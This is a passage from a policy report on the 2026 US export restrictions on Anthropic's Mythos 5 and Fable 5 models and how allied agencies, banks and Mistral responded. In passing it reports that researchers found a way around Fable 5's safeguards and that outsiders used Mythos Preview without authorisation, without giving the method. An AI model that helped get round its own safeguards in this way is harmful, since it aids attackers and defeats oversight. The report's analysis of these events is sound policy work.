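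One clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Because the clause covers only that section, the Commerce Department could still use its existing powers under other laws.

### The shutdown of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters blocked hacking requests along with many harmless ones. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

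Three days later, on a Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report by journalists who had seen the letter, gives Lutnick's stated reason: officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

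According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found this workaround and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic wanted the ban lifted, so its tests are not neutral evidence. But if the results are right, withholding Fable 5 would not have denied China's military this particular ability.

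Anthropic shut out Americans as well because the ban took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or internet connection in Texas does not establish the user's nationality. Even if Anthropic had confirmed that a customer was an American bank, the employee typing the request might have been Canadian.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers could still use Mythos Preview, including Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial equipment, while ENISA lost its access.

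The other models came back in stages:

- **26 June:** A second letter from Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. They were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned for users worldwide.

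Lifting the ban did not give allied defenders Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, although the law no longer required a licence for any of them. The government evidently kept some influence over who got access after giving up formal control.

The approved American organisations went 14 days without Mythos 5, roughly a tenth of the time it took an open-weight model to match it. Foreign partners went without it for longer. Both groups could use weaker models in the meantime, so the interruption mattered most for work that only Mythos 5 could do.

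### Export law and nationality

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter instead covered all foreigners.

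Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
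- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. People who use Fable 5 don't receive the model, only its answers over the internet. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The second ground is a reason to keep the models from Russian military intelligence, but it's hard to see how it justifies refusing them to a hospital in Toronto. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

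Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether other models had the same capability, what evidence the department had and what would persuade it to lift the ban (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore did not have to approve an order that cut off those allies' defenders.

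Export law has long restricted access to technology by nationality. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer, this counts as an export to France, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule makes some sense for the design of a missile part, but it works less well for a model on Anthropic's servers, because Anthropic can log what the engineer does and cut off access.

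A better test than nationality would consider what users intend to do, how well their employer protects its accounts, and whether a hostile government can force them to hand over what they find. Nationality is no evidence of the first two and little evidence of the third. The June order treated a British hospital's security team the same as a Russian intelligence officer, but it would have allowed access to an American criminal. A foreign spy could also get around the order by stealing an American's account.

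The Commerce Department soon moved away from this nationality test. Its letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of approved organisations. Access then depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality. Because all the approved employers were American, a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but one doing the same job at a French power company could not.

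### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). No export order required this, but OpenAI said the government had asked for a limited preview and knew which companies were taking part. It also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

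*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though the executive order disclaims it. Kessler gave the argument some support when he told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's voluntary process. A true licensing system would make it illegal to release a model without permission, whereas a company can now do so but risks having to withdraw the model within hours, as Anthropic did. That threat may be almost as effective as a licence requirement for a company with many foreign customers.

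The administration finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline and went through it with selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Most public information about it comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework excludes open models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that record who uses them.

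Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Tests of a nearly finished model are more informative, but a review that late is more likely to delay the release than to overlap with the company's own work. A full 30-day delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead time, or a seventh of a seven-month one, before any hospital or software maintainer got access.

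The framework's thresholds and list of trusted partners are also secret, according to Fortune (2026). Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sought the framework, the papers identifying the trusted partners, the terms for joining the clearinghouse (now called GOLD EAGLE) and the legal authority for both. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page framework dated 31 July, and no public version had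 appeared by early December. Allied governments may have learned more in private, but a hospital in Lyon cannot find out how to qualify.

### What the G7 and NATO discussed

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who described a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of trusted partners from the ban. One of them said delegates had raised it mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner.

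Another source said the partners could be countries or companies. The choice would have mattered a great deal to smaller operators. If France had been a partner, it might have been able to choose which of its hospitals and utilities got access. If the partners had been companies, Washington would probably have made those choices, and large multinationals would have been the most likely to be noticed.

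The leaders' joint statement contained much less. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, expected progress on access within weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think-tank RUSI, found that nothing conclusive came out of the leaders' meeting with the AI companies.

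NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the summit, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected allies to raise access informally while the official agenda barely mentioned it. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. No agreement on access from the summit has become public.

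| Document or proposal | Evidence for it | What it offered allies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Signed and published text | No promise; "trusted partners" undefined |
| G7 trusted partners scheme, 16 June | Unnamed diplomats | Possible exemption for some countries or companies |
| G7 joint statement, 17 June | Agreed text, as Reuters reported it | Closer coordination and a study of economic effects |
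| Lutnick's second letter, 26 June | Signed letter, as lawyers and Anthropic described it | Nothing; the approved organisations were American |
| Voluntary framework, 31 July | Unpublished text, described by unnamed sources | Unknown |

Once the Commerce Department withdrew the ban, the proposed exemption was no longer needed, which may be why the scheme went no further. Allies instead got access from the companies, for example through OpenAI's trusted access partnerships. These arrangements don't include a promise from the US government not to interrupt allies' access.

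### The case for control

The government had good reason to worry about Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, it could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Stanciuc reports that in a government test, a Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. A rival's intelligence service with the same model could presumably look for similar weaknesses. American agencies were also testing Mythos for espionage, so they had an interest in keeping it from the countries they spy on.

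The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the Chinese spying campaign with Claude Code had shown that the risk of leaks and misuse was also real. Writing a normal regulation could have taken longer than the whole lead time, while Lutnick's letter took effect in an evening. The ban was also short. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls.

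These arguments justify strict control of Mythos 5 better than a worldwide ban on both models. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a few partners it had chosen, so the government could have reviewed that list and suspended anyone it distrusted. Fable 5 was open to the public, so screening its users individually would have been much harder. But it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not heard of anyone bypassing them to cause harm.

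### The defenders' objections

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the ban. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed it by 14 June. By 16 June it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

According to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), the signers argued that the ban could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Attackers could use other models or stolen accounts, while defenders who obeyed the law lost a tool they were using to find and fix flaws. The argument is strongest for Mythos 5, which vetted defenders had only just received. Nobody has shown that the interruption led to a successful attack, and it would be difficult to tell if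 it had.

Stamos also told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The later release of Mythos 5 to more defenders shows that this was too pessimistic, but Fable 5 did become somewhat less useful to them. To get the ban lifted, Anthropic added a filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

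Critics in Britain focused on the lack of published rules. RUSI contrasted the American order with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when European officials may demand access to a model. Secrecy is easier to defend for the NSA's hacking tests, since publishing them could help developers train models to pass, than for the conditions a hospital or utility must meet. The US government could publish those conditions, name the official who decides and offer an appeal without revealing anything about the tests. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

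Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected that the ban also affected foreign safety institutes and would leave countries with less shared evidence in a crisis. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order made no exception for it. If Lutnick's first letter had included a list of close allies, like the one in the withdrawn chip and AI rule of January 2025, the legal ban would not have applied to those countries, but Anthropic would still have needed time to work out which users qualified.

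## What excluded allies did: negotiate, buy elsewhere or build

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months before it could test one of Anthropic's Mythos models, and euro zone banks still had no access in July 2026. In the meantime, allied governments negotiated with Anthropic, turned to OpenAI and looked for suppliers closer to home. In October the French company Mistral released a model with strong cyber capabilities, which attackers could download as easily as defenders could. Mistral's security work with banks began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so the restrictions were not the only reason for that work.

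### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The European Commission began talks with Anthropic in April, but by late May they had stalled and Spanish officials called them deadlocked, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic argued that wider distribution would turn Mythos into a weapon, and the White House had opposed the company's request to give more organisations access.

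On 2 June Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* says the offer was for Mythos Preview. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund, a US think-tank, says it was for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released a week later. ENISA had little time to use either model, because the US export order cut off foreign users ten days after the offer.

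ENISA did not regain access when the order ended. On 1 July the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

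The 156 days between the launch of Glasswing and that announcement break down as follows:

- **7 April to 2 June:** 56 days before Anthropic made an offer.
- **2 to 12 June:** 10 days between the offer and the export order.
- **12 to 30 June:** 18 days under the order.
- **30 June to 10 September:** 72 days after the order ended.

The order was therefore in force for only about 12% of the wait. The later talks were about how far ENISA could use the model, according to the Dutch report *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). The order may also have prolonged those talks, since Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government in July.

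ENISA's access seems to be mainly for evaluation. Regnier spoke only of testing, and The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) says the purpose is to assess the model's cyber capabilities and defences. ENISA can compare Mythos 5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it already had, and tell national cyber agencies what kinds of attack to expect. It might also search the software that EU institutions run, as it has done with OpenAI's models, if Anthropic's terms allow it. But nothing public suggests that ENISA can give a Portuguese hospital or a Spanish bank access to the model.

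The legal basis for this access is uncertain. The French trade site BDM attributes it to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act in *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Article 55 requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and reduce their risks, but it doesn't give ENISA a right to use them. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access, which suggests it depends on the company's consent.

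ENISA also received an older model, Mythos 5, and could not use Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. About two months after ENISA got Mythos 5, an open-weight equivalent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available.

### What European banks and their supervisors asked for

In late April, two people familiar with the plans expected European banks to get Mythos within days or weeks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). Ten weeks later, on 7 July, euro zone banks still had no access, Canepa reported in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. JPMorganChase and Bank of America had been using the model since the launch.

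In April, Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse (Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain, Reuters). Michael Theurer, who sits on the bank's board, warned that companies without the technology could come to depend on state help (it-daily, *Banks worried*). The European Commission sought a way for European banks and companies to test their defences with the model (Banking Exchange, *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*).

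Some bankers were more patient. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but added, "I also think it's right that access is limited for now", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Nagel's proposal to give the model to every bank would have been hard to reconcile with any limit, because it would have created thousands of accounts that a thief could steal.

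The supervisors could not provide the tool themselves. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in May that the ECB was at a disadvantage in studying defences because it had no access to the tool, according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that EU law provides for realistic test attacks on banks but doesn't guarantee them the tools a real attacker might use.

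The ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, therefore focused on what banks could do without Mythos. Her letter of 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave the largest euro zone banks until 31 October to submit plans for patching faster, protecting internet-facing systems, monitoring for intruders and checking their suppliers. Banks could use AI tools to look for flaws where appropriate, with human oversight. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February.

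These were sensible priorities, since Glasswing had shown that flaws took longer to fix than to find. But a French bank following Buch's advice still could not search its own payment software as thoroughly as JPMorganChase could. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole EU financial system, said on the same day that AI providers had to be part of a coordinated response (ESRB), though the ECB has no power to make an American AI company take part.

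### Britain, South Korea, Japan and Australia

Britain had the earliest evaluation access of any ally, but its banks gained little operational access from it. In mid-July Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the finance ministry on AI, said that very few banks in Britain could use Mythos and that most of them were local branches of American lenders. In *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Seers reports that the head of one of the largest British banks said big lenders had no timetable for access. Anthropic told Seers that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States. Both accounts can be true if those organisations did not yet include the big British banks.

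South Korea did better. In June its internet security agency KISA, the electronics maker Samsung and the phone company SK Telecom each confirmed that they would join Glasswing, according to CPO Magazine. That would give the country a national cyber agency, a maintainer and an operator in the programme. The Standard reported in May that Japan's three largest banks were likely to get access.

| Organisation | Main kind of access | Position on the date given |
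|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Evaluation | Testing Mythos Preview in April |
| Japan's three largest banks | Operational | Likely to get access, in May |
| KISA, Samsung and SK Telecom | Operational | Due to join Glasswing, in June |
| Euro zone banks | Operational | No access on 7 July |
| Large British banks | Operational | No timetable in mid-July |
| ENISA | Evaluation | Testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |

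Membership in the Five Eyes alliance did not determine this order. A South Korean phone company was due to join before the largest British banks had a date, although Britain is a member and South Korea is not.

Australia, another member, had reason to worry that the alliance might not be enough to secure access. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* compares advanced models to fighter aircraft. The United States sells Australia the F-35 but never sold it the F-22. The article advises Australia to seek privileged access through the alliance while investing in partnerships with Japan, South Korea, France, Britain and Canada. It suggests Australia could use its critical minerals and computing infrastructure to make other countries depend on it. Australia became an OpenAI partner in June, but OpenAI may have agreed to gain customers, without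 any such bargaining.

### Mistral's alternative

Before April, Mistral was already helping its banking customers use AI to find security flaws. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, Mistral began working on an off-the-shelf version that it could sell more widely, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). BNP Paribas, the euro zone's largest bank, and several other European institutions helped with the project.

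On 6 October Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a new general model that it had trained on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The company said it planned to build specialised models on top of Large 4. The public used a moderated version, while selected security companies, partners and state authorities tested one with fewer restrictions. On 29 October Mistral released the model for download (Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026)). The selected testers had a head start of 23 days, compared with about seven months for Anthropic's launch partners.

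According to Mistral, its model scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real flaw and then patching it, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The result shows that Mistral's model is useful to a defender who can't get approval for a restricted one, but it doesn't show that the model is more skilled than the two that refused, or how it compares with Mythos 5, which refuses less. A Swiss trade magazine found the model less impressive at programming (Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026)), which could matter when a bank needs to write a fix.

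A European bank can run Mistral Large 4 on its own servers, where neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch it off. Mistral also can't cut off a criminal who runs the model this way. Europe still partly depends on the United States, which controls exports of the American-designed chips Mistral used to train the model.

### Which plans the restrictions caused

Some of the European projects that look like responses to the Mythos restrictions began before them. In February, BNP Paribas signed a three-year deal for Mistral's general models. The British finance ministry published an AI plan for the financial sector in July, and Rees cited the lack of access to Mythos as a reason for Britain to build its own models. Some of that work probably began before Mythos, since the ministry appointed Rees in January.

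The German Marshall Fund also cites the June announcement by France's domestic intelligence agency that it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product. Replacing a system that analyses an intelligence service's data takes far longer than a few weeks, so the decision can't have been mainly a reaction to that month's export order.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Link to the Mythos restrictions |
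|---|---|---|
| BNP Paribas' deal with Mistral | February | None; it came first |
| Mistral's off-the-shelf security product | Reported in May | Strong; meant for banks without Mythos |
| French intelligence agency's replacement of Palantir | June | Weak; different software and a long process |
| British AI plan for finance | July | Partial; work probably began earlier |
| European Commission's plan for AI and cybersecurity | July | Likely; it seeks secure access to advanced models |
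| Mistral's coalition for computing capacity | August | Unclear; part of a wider push for independence |

The clearest effect was on Mistral's security product, which went from work for existing customers to a product for the wider market. The Commission's July plan aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to arrange secure access to them, so it involves negotiating as much as building. The EU also plans to spend more on technology in general, rather than specifically on a European rival to Mythos.

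The computing coalition is more ambitious. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) describes plans for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. If each of the 3,800 chips used to train Mistral Large 4 needed about two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster drew about 7.6 megawatts. One gigawatt could power more than 130 such clusters. But 2030 is much too late for a bank that has a lead time of only four to seven months to find its security flaws.

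### Buying from China

Rees also suggested that Britain build relationships with AI companies in China and France, so it would depend less on American ones. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 could. US export law can't stop a European bank from downloading one of them.

There is better evidence of interest in Chinese models than of a switch to them. In October, European and US regulators were asking banks about Chinese-built models (Constantin 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*), which suggests they expected some banks to use them. But American banks faced similar questions, and some had Mythos, so exclusion can't fully explain the interest. Lower running costs are another possible reason.

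Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that turning to China would leave Europe with a deeper and more damaging dependence than its present one on the United States. This applies most to services that run on a Chinese company's computers. A bank that downloads a Chinese model can keep its data on its own computers and continue using the model if relations with China worsen. But it still has to check the model for hidden weaknesses, and it depends on the maker for better versions.

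### Encryption export limits in the 1990s

The US limits on encryption exports are the best-known case of an American security restriction helping foreign competitors. For much of the 1990s, American companies generally needed special permission to export software with keys longer than 40 bits, while customers in the US could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit ones. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in about eight days.

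While the United States limited exports of strong encryption, foreign companies sold it. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in late 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms. Some foreign sellers advertised that American products came with weak encryption or export paperwork. The US government dropped most of its export limits in January 2000.

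The survey supports the claim that restrictions give foreign companies a selling point, as they did for Mistral. It doesn't show how many of the 805 products were developed because of the restrictions. Britain, Germany and Switzerland had their own cryptographers, and the growth of the internet would have created demand for encryption anyway.

Encryption was also much easier to copy. A few programmers could build a strong product from a published algorithm, whereas Mistral needed thousands of scarce chips. Encryption mainly protects its user, though criminals use it too, while a model like Mythos can also be used to attack someone else's bank. Foreign encryption therefore didn't put American computers at risk the way a foreign open-weight model can.

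The practice of selling foreigners a weaker version is a closer parallel. Chicago Policy Review uses the phrase "export-grade intelligence" for a future in which allies receive less capable AI models than Americans do. ENISA's access in September fits that description, since the agency got Mythos 5 while some vetted American organisations had Mythos 5.1. The gap did not last, because Anthropic opened its newer models to applicants in October.

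### Britain's bomb and the 1958 agreement

British scientists had worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. In August 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Congress then relaxed the law, and the two countries signed an agreement in July 1958 to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

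This exclusion lasted almost twelve years and left the United States with a nuclear-armed ally. Allies also learned that building a capability can win back access. The amended American law allowed the government to share weapon designs only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, which in practice meant Britain. If Washington treated AI the same way, each excluded ally would have a reason to build a model just to qualify.

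But Britain would probably have wanted a bomb even without the McMahon Act. In December 1945, eight months before Congress acted, its government had approved a reactor to make plutonium. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, described the decision as almost instinctive for a country that saw itself as a great power. The Act made the work slower and more expensive, but it was not the main reason Britain pursued it.

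The comparison also fails on speed and secrecy. Britain took more than five years from its decision to its first test, while an advantage in AI-enabled hacking lasts months. Britain kept its designs secret, whereas Mistral published its model for anyone to download.

The EU regained access without first having to build its own model. ENISA received Mythos 5 almost a month before Mistral previewed its new model. Competition between American companies may have helped more. OpenAI had offered the EU its cyber model about three weeks before Anthropic's June offer, so the EU could bargain with Anthropic even if it couldn't build a rival model.

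### Whether allies would have sought independence anyway

Supporters of strict limits can reply that Europe wanted its own technology long before Mythos. The Next Web lists earlier European efforts in cloud computing, payments and chips, and BNP Paribas' February deal shows that large banks were already willing to buy from Mistral. On this view, giving ENISA access in April would not have stopped Europe from building its own.

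That is probably right about the general direction, but the restrictions made the case for independence more urgent. When American models were available to everyone, a European bank that chose a weaker domestic model gave up performance to guard against a cut-off that might never come. After 12 June, the bank had seen a cut-off happen. According to Axios, A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were concluding from the American approach, "We'll build around what we can't".

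A second allied capability can also make the whole alliance safer, even when allies trust the first supplier. If a faulty update or a legal order takes Anthropic's models offline during an attack, a power company that also uses Mistral can continue its investigation. Models trained by different companies may also find different flaws.

How much this harms the United States depends mainly on how allies release what they build. If Mistral had kept its model on its own servers and checked its users, European defenders would have had a backup while attackers still had to wait. By publishing the model, Mistral gave defenders more control over it but lost the ability to refuse anyone. Allies have more reason to accept that tradeoff when they expect the United States to cut them off.

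Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington reduce this fear by telling allies what determines their level of access, when it can restrict that access and how it will protect them from suddenly losing it. In return, allies would report incidents, meet common security standards and limit who else could use the models. This deal could weaken the case for an open European model, but it could not remove the wish for a European supplier.

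### Countries outside every circle

Most countries could neither negotiate as the EU did nor build as France did. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), by the British think-tank Chatham House, warned on 3 June that most of the world's governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. The paper was about that spring's restricted models and came out before Anthropic opened applications and companies released comparable open models.

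A country without access can align itself with the United States or China, perhaps by offering an AI company energy, data or favourable treatment in exchange. But Chatham House points out that such a deal doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The June export order, issued nine days after that warning, showed that even close American allies had no such guarantee.

Chatham House prefers that these countries coordinate. A loose network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan already shares information about AI risks, and it could also help members respond to an attack. The network could remind AI companies that its members are potential customers who need to trust the product. But it was not designed for political action, and it can't give Kenya a model that Anthropic or the US government wants to withhold.

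Open-weight models give these countries access to cyber capabilities without anyone's permission, but they are not cheap to run. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Storing them at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A national cyber agency could rent that much hardware for a few days to check its most important systems. A small water company would need the agency to run the checks for it, and would then have to find someone to install the fixes.

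## Comparing the cases: a rule for the order of access

Holders of cyber capabilities have chosen early recipients based on the recipients' ability to fix a flaw, the number of people they protect, their identity, their alliance or their nationality. Ability to fix is the best starting point, because a few maintainers can prevent a great deal of damage, and nationality is the worst. Allied agencies and small operators are harder to rank, since the case for admitting them depends on how much lead time is left and how likely they are to leak.

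### The cases side by side

| Case | Capability | Who chose | Main rule | What leaked | Who was left out, and the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017 | Details of two processor flaws | Chip makers | Ability to fix | Outsiders worked out the flaws from public Linux changes | Smaller cloud companies and US-CERT; Congress demanded answers |
| Microsoft's partner programme, since 2008 | Details of flaws in Microsoft products | Microsoft | Reach; later also reporting laws | One partner leaked; Microsoft suspected two more leaks | Chinese partners get less; several stayed on the lower terms |
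| China's reporting rules, since 2021 | Flaws in companies' products | Chinese government | Nationality | No traced leak, but intelligence offices have a route to the reports | Foreign defenders; Microsoft cut its notice to firms under such laws |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | A secret Windows exploit | NSA | Intelligence value | Thieves stole and published it | Microsoft and the public; the White House later published its disclosure rules |
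| Encryption warning, 2026 | Weaknesses in current cryptography | US government and two AI companies | Alliance and ability to fix | Experts guessed the target from official advice | EU officials; they feared depending on US agencies |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Ability to fix and reach | Outsiders used the model from launch day | ENISA and European banks; they negotiated or turned to OpenAI and Mistral |
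| Trusted Access for Cyber, 2026 | OpenAI's cyber models | OpenAI | Identity and purpose | No public case | Operators too small to use it safely; some get help through vendors |
| US export order, 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Nationality | No known leak | All foreigners; security experts protested and diplomats discussed exemptions |

Only one proven leak in the table came from a chosen recipient, Microsoft's partner DPTech, though holders tend to worry that recipients will leak. Thieves took EternalBlue from the NSA itself. The group that used Mythos Preview on launch day included a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors. Outsiders inferred Meltdown from the repair work and guessed the target of the encryption warning from official advice. A shorter list of recipients would not have prevented any of the last four cases. The record is incomplete, though, because a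 spy who stole a partner's access would try to hide the theft.

Excluded groups got results when they had power over the holder. Congress could summon the chip companies, so Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security before its next disclosure. The EU could offer Anthropic a large market and had OpenAI as an alternative. African governments had much less to bargain with. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says that no African organisation had access to Mythos, and that "no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi, or Pretoria can alter it". Anthropic has not named most of its partners, so outsiders can't confirm the claim about access. The paper also predicts that attackers will benefit first once similar models spread, since they don't need anyone's approval.

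### What early access achieved

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best measurement of the value of early access. It uses public vulnerability records from January 2024 to October 2026 to compare 13 Glasswing firms, including Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. It measures how the gap between the two groups changed after the launch, so a trend that affected both equally can't explain the result.

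Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 a month each. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix reported ones, but open-source maintainers built up a large backlog over the same period. One explanation is that most of the 13 firms can change their own code. Another is that makers usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so the public record would omit many unfixed flaws.

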